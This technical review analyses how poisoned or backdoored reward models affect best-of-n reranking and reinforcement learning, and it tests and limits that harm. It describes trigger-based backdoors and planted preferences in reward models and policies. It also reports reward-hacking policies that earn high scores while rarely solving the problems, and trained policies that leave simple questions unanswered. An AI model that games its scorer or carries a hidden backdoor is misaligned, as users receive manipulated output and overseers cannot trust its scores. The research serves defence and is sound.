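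On pairs with otherwise similar content, the contaminated scorer gave the "AI" version 0.6 points more on average. Among the answers it ranked in best-of-n, those with the keyword scored 8.5 points higher on average. The two figures come from different texts, so they aren't strictly comparable, but most of the 8.5-point gap seems to reflect quality rather than the learned preference for the word. In a control experiment where the two kinds of answers were about equally good, the share of answers with the keyword did not rise with n.

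Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned two clean models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, that had no link between the keyword and quality. With best-of-n and a clean scorer, the keyword became slightly rarer as n rose from 4 to 16, falling from 15.6% to 13.4% for Qwen and from 17.6% to 14.8% for Llama. With contaminated scorers, they ran reinforcement learning on these models instead of best-of-n, and the keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. These results show that a contaminated scorer can shift a clean policy, but not how the shift in a reranked output depends on n.

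They also mixed small amounts of contaminated data into HH-RLHF, trained scorers on the mixtures and used them for best-of-n. Amplification appeared when 5% of the pairs were contaminated, and it was about as strong as with the fully contaminated dataset. That proportion is close to the 4.6% that Baumgärtner and colleagues used. But in the contaminated pairs here, too, the answers with the keyword tended to be better, so the scorer could have learned to reward quality as well as the word.

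In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained a reward model on each version. A fixed policy generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward models chose among n of them, with n ranging from 1 to 64. A reward model trained on the original labels then rated the choices. As more labels were swapped, the benefit of a larger n shrank, and at 50% it was practically zero.

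The corrupted scorers' ratings of their own choices still kept rising with n. This would happen even if the ratings were random, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average larger than the highest of two. A rising score is therefore not evidence that selection is working. Wu used a suitable design, with a fixed policy, a corrupted scorer and seven values of n, but random swaps favour no particular kind of answer. The results measure lost quality but do not show how often a chosen target would appear.

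*BiasReducer* (2026) compares an original and a corrected reward model on the same pools of answers at n = 16, 64 and 256. Its measures include how often the selected answer is needlessly wordy. The biases it studies arose naturally in training, but the same comparison would suit a poisoned reward model well.

The missing experiment would take little computation, because one pool of scored answers is enough to estimate results for many values of n. The rank formula of Gui and colleagues, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) restates as a covariance, requires only one set of scores and a record of which answers are target responses. Baumgärtner and colleagues scored 32 answers for every prompt, so they could have estimated the whole curve from n = 1 to n = 32 without generating more text.

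## Why training on the same score can carry less of the error, or more

A developer can use a reward model to rerank a policy's answers or to train the policy by reinforcement learning. If the reward model is poisoned, reranking passes the error to the user in one step. Training adds several steps between the reward model and the output, and these can filter out the error or amplify it far more than a single selection could.

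The usual training methods are *policy-gradient* methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In each round of training, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the scorer rates them. An answer that scores above a baseline, such as the average for its prompt, has a positive *advantage*, and the update adjusts the policy's weights to make that answer slightly more likely. Answers below the baseline become slightly less likely. After hundreds of updates, the developer deploys the policy without the scorer, and users get a single answer to each prompt.

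### What stands between the score and the policy

Training can only reinforce what the policy writes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* with mathematics problems that have a wrong reference answer. If the policy never produces the wrong answer, every attempt gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If it sometimes produces that answer, training reinforces the mistake.

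Best-of-n has to draw the target response anew for every request, whereas a training run can learn from draws across all its prompts. Each run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) had 600 updates, with 64 prompts per update and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 307,200 answers. A target response with a sampling rate of 0.1% would appear about 300 times. Each appearance can also push the model strongly toward that response. If one answer in a GRPO group of eight passes and the rest fail, the passing answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each.

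The update also averages over many prompts that share the same weights, so a bonus that applies to only a few prompts competes with what the model learns from the rest. Yang and colleagues trained a model on a set of problems, half of which had wrong labels. Early in training, accuracy on the mislabelled problems rose about as fast as on the others, because what the model learned from correct labels carried over. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind.

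A bonus must also yield more reward than the other ways of earning a high score. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi (2026), whose *Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, report that when the checker always accepted these answers, accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the error and training was close to normal. A policy that can solve most of the tasks gets more reward by solving them than by using a trick that works half the time.

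Best-of-n has no such threshold. When target responses are rare, a bonus that is large enough to win but applies to only half of them still has about half its full effect.

Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. If the scores of target responses have the same distribution as those of ordinary answers, shifted by a net advantage a, the odds of a target response rise by a factor of e^(a/β). This holds for any distribution of scores for which the average of e^(r/β) is finite.

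The table applies the formula to a target with a sampling rate of 1% and a net advantage of 1.

| Penalty coefficient β | Factor on the odds | Target share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

For comparison, best-of-n at n = 32 gives about 5% if scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Training therefore carries less of the error than reranking when the penalty is strong, and far more when it is weak. Wang, Du and colleagues used β = 0.005 on scores with roughly that spread, which would give a factor of e²⁰⁰ for a one-point bonus. At that setting, only the length of the run and competition from other rewards would limit the bonus's effect.

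Gao and colleagues found that the penalty in their PPO runs had much the same effect as stopping earlier. When the policy had moved a given distance, gold quality was the same whatever the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on other training settings. Such a penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't steer it away from the planted error.

### A backdoor that reached the scorer but not the policy

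The clearest case of training losing a planted error comes from the 2023 experiments of Rando and Tramèr, in which a secret trigger word in the prompt made the reward model prefer harmful answers. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and preference data from Anthropic. With 0.5% of the preferences poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. (These are the figures in the paper's detailed results; its introduction gives 75% and 44%.)

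They then trained policies with PPO on the poisoned reward models and had them answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared in the policy only when at least 5% of the preferences were poisoned, or about 2,100 comparisons. Poisoning 0.5%, or 212 comparisons, had been enough to break the reward model.

The policy changed between 4% and 5% poisoning, but the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell only from 30.4% to 28.2%, which does not explain the change. Rando and Tramèr reused the reward model's prompts for PPO, so besides making the reward model more confident, more poisoning put more triggered prompts into PPO training. At 3%, the attack succeeded if they ran PPO for two passes over the data or restricted the poisoning to one topic, murder. Two passes at 3% were still less effective than one at 5%, even though they included more triggered prompts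 in total. This suggests that the share of triggered prompts in each update matters more than their total number, as one would expect if the other prompts dilute their effect.

Rando and Tramèr did not run best-of-n on any of these reward models, so its effect at 0.5% has to be inferred. The trigger is in the prompt, so the policy would only have to write a harmful answer. An accuracy of 42.5% means that the poisoned reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of pairs, compared with 26.7% for the clean one. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores with equal spread, and the policy's candidates resemble the test pairs, best-of-n with the poisoned model at n = 32 would make rare harmful answers about 1.7 times as common as the policy writes them. The clean model would cut them to about an eighth of the policy's rate.

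On these assumptions, someone who knew the trigger would get about 14 times as many harmful answers as with a clean scorer. Most of that difference comes from losing the clean scorer's protection. If the policy almost never writes harmful answers, they would still be rare in the output.

### How training builds an error up

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training on a faulty verifier as natural selection, in which each type of answer spreads or dies out according to its advantage over the average. In the simplest version, the advantage is constant and the log-odds of a target rise at a steady rate. A target that starts at 0.01% of answers then takes only a third longer to reach half of them than one that starts at 0.1%. In a single pass of best-of-n, by contrast, a target ten times as rare usually ends up with about a tenth of the share. The model does not account for the chance that a real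 run never samples a very rare target.

As with iterated best-of-n training, the n-fold cap on a single selection doesn't apply.

Random errors don't build up like this. *Rate or Fate?* finds that they mostly change the speed of learning, as long as the verifier is better than chance. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues, however, that real verifiers usually follow fixed rules, so their mistakes aren't random. Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting results by asking whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. In one study they review, a language-model judge accepted certain stock openings as correct answers, and 94% of the policy's outputs became one such phrase. In another, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed. So whether training picks up an error can depend on chance, even when the scorer and settings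 are fixed.

A poisoned scorer gives the policy a fixed rule to learn. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), flipping 5% of labels, chosen by a method called RankPoison, left the reward model almost neutral between longer and shorter answers. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on that reward model with PPO still wrote longer answers, averaging 86 tokens compared with 63 for a policy trained on clean labels, and its answer was the longer of the two on 73% of prompts. The attack failed with 1% of labels flipped and needed at least 3%, and more passes of PPO strengthened it.

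In a second test, the planted preference was for exclamation marks. Their reported frequency in responses rose from 1.7% with clean training to 76.3% with poisoned training. If 1.7% were the sampling rate, best-of-n could reach at most 42% at n = 32. It would need n = 84 to reach 76.3%, even with a scorer that always ranked responses with exclamation marks first. The comparison is rough because the 1.7% comes from a trained policy that always chose its most likely next token.

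Training also spread the error to prompts on which the scorer was almost unaffected. When the length attack applied only to questions with the word "How", the reward model's preference for longer answers on other prompts barely moved, from 43.6% to 44.3%, but the policy's answers to those prompts still grew from 62 to 71 tokens on average. Reranking can't spread an error this way because it handles each prompt separately. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar spread in their experiments. Once the policy had learned their backdoor, the backdoor also worked on topics that PPO had not covered.

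A stronger bias in the reward model didn't always lead to a stronger bias in the policy. When Wang and colleagues varied how long they trained the reward model, the version with the strongest preference for longer answers produced the policy with the shortest ones.

Wang, Du and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning using the same kind of scorer, without an attacker. They used small reward models as scorers, with n up to 256, and two larger reward models as the gold standard. With one pairing of policy and scorer, formatting accounted for 35% of the undeserved gain in score by the end of training. Best-of-n showed no such effect because it could only choose among what the starting policy wrote.

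Another of their scorers gave higher scores to displays of diligence than to answers. Policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, often explaining how to look the answer up instead. They did not test best-of-n on these questions. The scorers also gave neither higher nor lower scores to answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion, and training did not make that habit more common. A planted bonus raises the score, so it is the kind of error that training amplifies.

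### Effects that outlast the scorer

After reinforcement learning, replacing the scorer no longer undoes the damage, because the change is in the policy's weights.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor of this kind without altering the scorer. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) trains a policy on tasks that a program can check. They added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary tasks, about 2% of the data. On the poisoned prompts, the policy lost the task reward if it refused a harmful request. After GRPO training, harmful requests with the trigger succeeded between 60.5% and 76.3% of the time across five models and three kinds of task, up from between 9.0% and 24.6%.

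These figures count a success if any of eight sampled answers was harmful, so they overstate how likely a single answer is to be harmful. Even so, the mean score for harmful behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model rose sevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.35. The experiment shows that training can also be corrupted through its prompts, a route that reranking with a clean policy lacks. It doesn't measure how a poisoned score spreads, because the verifier graded the tasks correctly throughout.

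The 200 prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes, whereas Rando and Tramèr found that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. The studies differ in too many ways to say why their results do. Guo and colleagues trained for five passes instead of one, and a reliable checker scored their policy's outputs instead of a reward model that first had to learn the error. In their comparison of three methods, Rando and Tramèr's was the least effective.

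Removing such a backdoor is difficult. Four defences that Guo and colleagues tried on a 3-billion-parameter model left the backdoor's success rate at 56.5% to 61.5%, down from 68.9%. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) took a policy backdoored through fine-tuning and gave it three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time, against 99.7% before. The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the reward never penalised the policy's response to it.

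Even when the fault is in the scorer, a correction during training may come too late. Gupta and Joshi describe runs that alternated a faulty checker with a correct one. The runs had to use the correct checker on every second step to prevent the worst collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### In what sense best-of-n is the most direct channel

Best-of-n has the fewest steps between score and output, so a bonus that is too weak, too unreliable or too rare across prompts to survive training can still change what users see, starting with the first request.

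Reranking affects the output more directly, but training can exceed the n-fold cap on reranking, spread an error to other prompts and preserve it after the scorer is gone. Neither Rando and Tramèr nor Wang and colleagues reranked answers with their poisoned scorers, so how reranking and training compare for a given scorer remains untested in these attacks.

A developer may also train a policy on a reward model and then rerank its answers with the same model, which compounds the two effects. If training raises a target's sampling rate from 0.1% to 1%, the maximum chance that reranking 32 samples returns it rises from 3.2% to 27.5%.

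## Testing a scorer for poisoning before it is used for selection

Best-of-n only picks from answers that already exist, so an operator can find out what a scorer would select without putting it in front of users. The test needs a stored pool of answers, scores from two scorers, and a record of which answers have the attribute of concern, such as praise for a brand. The steps are:

1. Choose prompts that resemble real traffic, and add more on topics an attacker would care about.
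2. Draw a large pool of answers to each prompt, once, using the production policy and its decoding settings.
3. Score every answer with the scorer under test and with a *reference scorer*, a second scorer trained on data from a separate source.
4. Label each answer for the attributes of concern without looking at the scores.
5. For each attribute and each scorer, plot the attribute's share among selected answers against n.

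The reference scorer needs separate training data because two reward models that learned from the same poisoned dataset could give matching curves. Using a different base model does not guarantee separate data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five public reward models, three of which shared a training pipeline despite differing in size and base model.

The test should score answers by the same procedure as production. If production averages three calls to a language-model judge for each answer, the test should too. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) treats the number of calls as part of the selection rule, because changing it can change which answers win. The paper also shows that an operator who judges the winners by the scores that selected them will overestimate their value. Attribute labels avoid this problem as long as they don't depend on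 the scores.

A text search can find a brand name, but finding praise takes a classifier, and its false positives can outnumber the real target responses when those are rare. If 0.1% of answers are target responses and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, about ten in every eleven flagged answers are false positives. Best-of-n selects mostly from the highest-scoring answers, so a person can correct the labels that matter most by checking only those. At n = 32, the highest-scoring tenth of the pool accounts for about 97% of selections.

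*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides a good reason to check selected items by hand. It compared best-of-16 images from a base model with single images from a version trained by reinforcement learning. People judged best-of-16 to be 5.5 percentage points worse. Scores from an automatic judge similar to the selecting model showed no gap, while scores from one similar to the training reward showed a gap about twice as large as people did.

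### Computing the curve from one pool

There is no need to generate new batches for each n, because the operator can average over every possible batch from the pool. Rank the M answers from 1 (highest score) to M. The answer at rank j wins if the batch contains it and the other n − 1 answers all come from the M − j ranked below it. Therefore

P(rank j wins) = C(M − j, n − 1) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Adding up this probability over the ranks of the target responses gives their share among selected answers.

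A random batch from the pool has the same distribution as n fresh draws, so this estimate is unbiased for every n up to M. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use one pool to evaluate many values of n in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. With 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 mathematics problems, they found that accuracy peaked and then fell as n grew, while the average score of the selected answers kept rising.

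Suppose a pool of ten answers has target responses at ranks 1 and 4, and n = 3. The pool yields C(10, 3) = 120 possible batches. The top-ranked answer wins all 36 batches that contain it. The fourth-ranked answer wins the 15 batches that pair it with two of the six answers below it. Target responses therefore win 51 of 120 batches, or 42.5%, although they make up only 20% of the pool. The table also shows a reference scorer that ranks the same two answers fifth and eighth.

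| n | Scorer under test | Reference scorer | Worst case for this pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 15.6% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 9.2% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 56.0% | 2.0% | 77.8% |

In the worst case, the scorer ranks both target responses at the top. For K target responses in a fixed pool of M, the worst-case probability of selecting one is 1 − C(M − K, n)/C(M, n). This replaces the usual formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives 48.8% for n = 3 and p = 20%. That is too low here because a batch can't contain the same stored answer twice.

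The binomial coefficients become enormous in large pools, so *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels their common factors. An equivalent method starts with n/M for the top answer and multiplies by (M − j − n + 1)/(M − j) to get from rank j to rank j + 1.

Tied answers should share the average probability of the ranks they occupy. Sorting alone keeps them in file order, which would favour target responses if the file listed them first. If the top four answers in the example tied, each should win 20.8% of batches, but sorting would give them between 12.5% and 30%. Even reward models with a continuous output produce many ties. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, pools of 960 answers had only 6–40% as many distinct scores as answers, depending on the configuration, because the scores were stored at low precision.

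The final curve is the average over prompts. To estimate its uncertainty, the operator should resample whole prompts, because even a thousand answers to one prompt provide little information about other prompts. Using the same resampled prompts for both scorers makes the comparison fair.

### Reading the curve

If an attribute is unrelated to the score, its curve stays flat at the attribute's share of the pool. A rising curve means the scorer tends to rank answers with the attribute higher, whether because of poisoning, an ordinary bias, or because those answers are better.

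The most suspicious result is a rare attribute that becomes almost n times as common. That happens only if nearly every answer with the attribute outranks nearly all the others, including the best ones. An ordinary preference usually has a much weaker effect. If scores are normal with equal spread, a rare attribute that wins 60% of pairwise comparisons becomes only about twice as common at n = 32. A curve well below the worst case can still be a problem. The curve can also change direction as n changes, so the plot should cover every n the operator might use.

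The reference scorer helps distinguish the effects of poisoning from differences in quality. Without one, an operator might attribute a preference to poisoning when a clean scorer has it too, as the clean scorer in Best-of-Venom did on the Reddit data. A large gap between the curves needs an explanation, but either scorer could be at fault. For example, the reference may give low scores to responses that mention brand names. A third scorer can help identify which one is at fault.

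A scorer can be poisoned even if the two curves rise together, because the policy may write better answers when it includes the attribute, as it did in the experiments of Hahm and colleagues. Matched pairs, in which the two answers have similar content but only one has the attribute, can show whether the attribute itself raises the score. In those experiments, where the attribute was a keyword, the contaminated scorer gave the version with the keyword the higher score in 76.9% of such pairs, while four independent reward models consistently scored the version without it higher. An operator can make such pairs by adding the attribute to answers already in the pool or removing it from them.

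### How large the pool must be

If the pool contains no target responses, the curve stays at zero no matter how high the scorer would rate one. If the model produces a target response 0.1% of the time, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

Estimating the amplification factor takes many target responses. Even when an attribute is unrelated to the score, a single target response gives a very noisy estimate, because it usually ranks too low to win but occasionally lands near the top. The single-response estimate averages 1, with a standard deviation of √(n²/(2n − 1) − 1), or about 3.9 at n = 32. Averaging over 100 target responses reduces the standard error to about 0.4. At n = 1,000, the same precision would take about 3,300 responses.

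If the model gives the target response 0.1% of the time, collecting 100 of them takes about 100,000 answers. Spreading these over 1,000 relevant prompts, with 100 answers each, also covers more of the traffic. Each prompt's pool of M answers should be several times larger than n, because when n = M only the top-scoring answer in the pool counts.

A very strong preference takes far fewer prompts to detect. If five target responses to five different prompts each rank first out of 100, the probability of this happening by chance is one in ten billion. The high rankings could still reflect quality, so the comparison with the reference scorer remains necessary.

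When target responses are too rare to collect, the operator can instruct the policy to write some. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes a similar experiment on prompts in which a user states a false belief. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then compared the two groups' average scores. As n grew, best-of-n made agreement more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. The best-of-n test used answers that a different model had written without instructions to agree or correct.

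A pool that is half target responses can't directly forecast their share in production. Instead, the operator counts how many of the M₀ ordinary answers each target response outscores. If that number is L, the response contributes

n × C(L, n − 1) / C(M₀, n − 1),

and the average over target responses estimates the amplification factor for a rare target. With 64 ordinary answers and n = 32, a response that beats all 64 contributes 32, while one that beats 60 contributes only 2.1. Multiplying the average by the natural sampling rate gives the expected share. The main weakness is that praise written on request may be more fluent or more blatant than praise the policy would write unprompted.

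### What accuracy and benchmark averages miss

In the Best-of-Venom and BadJudge experiments, routine accuracy checks did not reveal the poisoning, partly because accuracy barely changes when few test pairs involve the attribute. If only 0.5% of pairs do, reversing every one of those verdicts changes accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

Fein and colleagues in effect ran the opposite experiment. They removed biases from reward models by deleting the direction matching each bias from the models' internal activations. In one older model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. But across all five models, the length correction lowered average accuracy on that benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A narrow planted preference would probably be even harder to detect from average accuracy.

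A scorer's average accuracy can also hide a severe weakness in one category. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed, covering 13 kinds of flaw. A reward model with 3 billion parameters preferred the sound answer in 74% of test pairs overall. It was right every time on one kind of flaw, but only 21% of the time when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats.

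Some benchmarks contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search of RewardBench 2 for features that predict which answer is marked as better. In the safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label with perfect precision. A scorer could therefore earn points there just by recognising a stock phrase.

### The background of ordinary bias

Even unpoisoned reward models are easy to fool. The eight public models that Liu and colleagues tested scored the flawed answer at least as high as the other in 16% to 32% of pairs. Fein and colleagues tested five models on questions that the models could otherwise get right, but included a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

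Length bias can favour either long or short answers. The older model in the same study favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them so heavily that a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, public reward models gave higher average scores to agreement with a false belief on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

Scorers that check reasoning step by step have similar problems. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired worked solutions with unrelated questions. One of the two scorers in this test, a Qwen model, mostly continued to give high scores. When the researchers trained policies to maximise such scorers' ratings, the policies earned rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

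Ordinary biases are so common that a tester will find some favoured attribute in almost any scorer. These biases tend to be broad and to appear in scorers from different sources, while an attacker usually wants something narrower. Replacing the brand with a rival's name is a useful check, because a general bias toward product names should raise both scores. Similar scores don't rule out poisoning, though, because some of the bonus in Best-of-Venom seems to have carried over to rivals.

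It also helps to compare target responses with ordinary answers of similar length and confidence. However, matching on length can remove legitimate differences in reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers sometimes earn higher rewards because they contain more information. Writing style can also distort the comparison. Fein and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between each reward model's scores and the typical style of particular language models. The production policy should therefore write the target responses for a test, because another model's style may raise or lower their scores.

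None of these checks can show whether a preference was planted deliberately, because careless data collection can produce one as narrow as an attacker's. The cause makes little difference to the decision to deploy, since users would receive the same share of target responses either way. It matters more for deciding whether to trust anything else from the same supplier.

### When the attribute or trigger is unknown

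A tester who doesn't know what to look for can find leads by listing words, names and claims that are much more common among the answers one scorer selects than among the other's. Many of these leads will be false. A word that occurs in a single answer appears to be amplified n-fold if that answer happens to top its pool. The tester should therefore search one half of the prompts and confirm any finding on the other half.

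Automated tools can suggest further biases to test for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and reduced them to six suspected biases, including preferences for needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *BiasScope* (2026) searches for biases in language-model judges by altering answers to provoke mistakes, having the judge explain its verdicts, and using a second model to propose biases that might account for them. Both tools target ordinary biases, and neither is likely to reveal a preference for a brand that none of the examined answers mentions.

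Hahm and colleagues tried a method that needs no labels. They drew 512 answers per prompt and tested whether the high- and low-scoring ones formed separate clusters in a language model's internal representations. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for their altered policy and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the trigger. But the false-positive rate was 56%. The method also depends on the policy writing two distinct kinds of answer, which a clean policy may not do.

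A trigger in the prompt is harder to find, because a pool built from ordinary prompts may never activate it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with about 800 backdoored language models that generate text rather than score it. The models performed almost normally on clean tasks. Three search methods that used the models' gradients never recovered the trigger. Trying about 24,000 candidate words one at a time recovered it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list.

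The same search would be simpler for a scorer, because the tester can reuse the stored answers. The tester adds a candidate phrase to each prompt, scores the answers again, and checks whether target responses move up the ranking. Testing 24,000 phrases on 150 prompts means scoring a whole pool of answers for each of 3.6 million altered prompts, so a small pool or a shorter list is more practical. Even a long list of single words would miss a trigger that depends on a phrase or a topic.

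A tester might instead edit bad answers until the scorer ranks them above good ones. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tried 256 edits per step for up to 512 steps, and they warn that smaller searches can make a scorer look more robust than it is. A successful search doesn't prove that the scorer was poisoned. Tiwari and colleagues raised the average score of flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 by adding 100 optimised tokens, and the public scorer they used was not known to be poisoned. A clean policy would almost never write that sequence of tokens, so the weakness matters little for reranking unless someone can insert text into the candidates.

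## Limiting what a poisoned score can do

A scorer can pass every available test and still have a planted preference, because the tests cover only the attributes and triggers that someone thought to try. An operator can limit the damage by changing how the system uses the scores. The simplest changes need no extra model or labels, and they work even if nobody knows what the preference targets.

### A smaller n, or a random pick from the top k

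Reranking can multiply a target's sampling rate by at most n. For a target sampled 1% of the time, cutting n from 32 to 8 lowers the maximum chance that it is the final output from 27.5% to 7.7%. It also cuts the compute used for generation by three quarters, but it lowers quality if scores are normally distributed and accurate. In that case, the best of 32 answers is on average 2.07 standard deviations better than a single draw, and the best of 8 is 1.42 better. With a less accurate scorer, the loss may be smaller or absent. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which preference labels had 25% noise and quality fell once n passed 16.

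The operator can also keep all 32 draws and return one of the k highest-scoring answers at random. Suppose the scorer ranks every target response first and a batch contains K of them. Then min(K, k) of the k finalists are target responses, so the chance of returning one is min(K, k)/k, which is at most K/k. The average of K is np. Therefore

P(the output is a target response) ≤ np/k,

and the amplification factor is at most n/k. For n = 32, k = 4 and p = 1%, target responses make up at most 8% of outputs, compared with 27.5% when the top answer always wins. The bound holds for a bonus of any size, and it doesn't require independent draws.

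The table compares the two options, assuming scores are normally distributed. It gives the output's average score in standard deviations above the average for a single draw. The last column applies to a rare target.

| Rule | Average score of the output | Highest possible amplification | Amplification at a net advantage of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 2.07 | 32 | 5.5 |
| Random pick from the top 4 of 32 | 1.58 | 8 | 3.4 |
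| Best of 8 | 1.42 | 8 | 3.1 |

Picking at random from the top 4 of 32 draws gives a somewhat better answer than best-of-8 under the same cap of 8, but it needs four times as many draws. The highest average score possible under that cap comes from picking at random from the top eighth of everything the policy might write, because this gives the best answers the most weight the cap allows. With standard normal scores, that average is 1.65, and the top 4 of 32 already comes close to it.

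*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies *quantilisation*, in which an agent finds the states with a high observed reward and picks one of them at random. In a simple case where at most 0.1% of states have a corrupt reward, the agent's average loss is at most about 0.06. Randomising helps because an agent that maximises reward seeks out the states where the reward is wrong, as best-of-n does with a poisoned scorer. According to the paper, randomising would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were themselves random.

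Picking at random from the top k responses fails when the target is common. If the policy writes target responses 20% of the time, 32 draws contain about six of them. A scorer that ranks them first fills nearly all four final places with them, so about 97% of outputs are target responses. The rule also limits how often any rare answer is returned, including a good one, which hurts performance on hard problems. If only one of 32 attempts at a proof is correct, even a perfect scorer with k = 4 leads to that proof being returned only a quarter of the time.

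### Separate data sources and a veto

Baumgärtner and colleagues advise training the policy and the scorer on data from separate sources, which keeps poisoned scorer data from also raising the rate at which the policy samples target responses. If fine-tuning on poisoned data raised that rate from 0.1% to 2.3%, the share of target responses in their HH-RLHF data, the ceiling at n = 32 would go from 3.2% to 52.5%. Separate sources cost money, and the scorer may be less accurate if its training answers don't resemble the policy's. Having independent annotators label the policy's own answers can avoid that mismatch. An attacker can still poison both datasets, for instance through web text that both include.

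A second scorer can remove candidates before the first one ranks them. Suppose it discards the lower-ranked half. If its ranking doesn't depend on whether a response is a target, half of the target responses survive, and the ceiling for a 1% target falls from 27.5% to 14.8%. Cutting n to 16 would have the same effect with less compute. The second scorer is better than a smaller n only if it ranks target responses below ordinary ones. If it removes 90% of the target responses, the ceiling falls to 3.2%.

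In the Best-of-Venom experiments, clean scorers usually ranked target responses below good ordinary answers on HH-RLHF but above them on the Reddit data. A veto based on clean scores could therefore have worked well on HH-RLHF but worse than a smaller n on the Reddit data.

One rule that needs no cut-off puts both scores on the same scale and ranks each answer by the lower one. A target response's final score then can't exceed its score from the second scorer, however large the poisoned scorer's bonus. The target response keeps some advantage, because either scorer can give an ordinary answer a low score, but only the second can give a target response one. If the two sets of scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and the second scorer is neutral toward the target, a rare target becomes about 2.8 times as common at n = 32. That is far below the maximum of 32 times, but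 the increase can reach that maximum again if both scorers share the poison.

Adding more scorers helps less than it might seem. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, consider m equally accurate scorers whose errors have a correlation of η. In their model, the group is worth m/(1 + η(m − 1)) independent scorers, which never exceeds 1/η. At a correlation of 0.5, ten scorers are worth 1.8 independent ones. Scorers that learned from the same poisoned dataset would make the same planted error, so their number would hardly matter. (Averaging the weights of two judges, as in BadJudge, saves the second scoring pass but worked poorly for pairwise comparisons.)

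A veto also fails if it relies on the same faulty information as the score. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 movements at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the system chose the movement with the best predicted progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator, such as random shifts in the predicted positions of objects, then tried rejecting every movement it predicted to be unsafe. The system still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. More candidates gave it more chances to find a movement that was unsafe but looked safe in the faulty simulation.

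### Softer selection

*Soft best-of-n* makes a high score an advantage rather than a guarantee. It draws n answers and returns answer i with probability

e^(λrᵢ) / (e^(λr₁) + … + e^(λrₙ)),

where r is the score and λ sets how sharply the rule favours high scores. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

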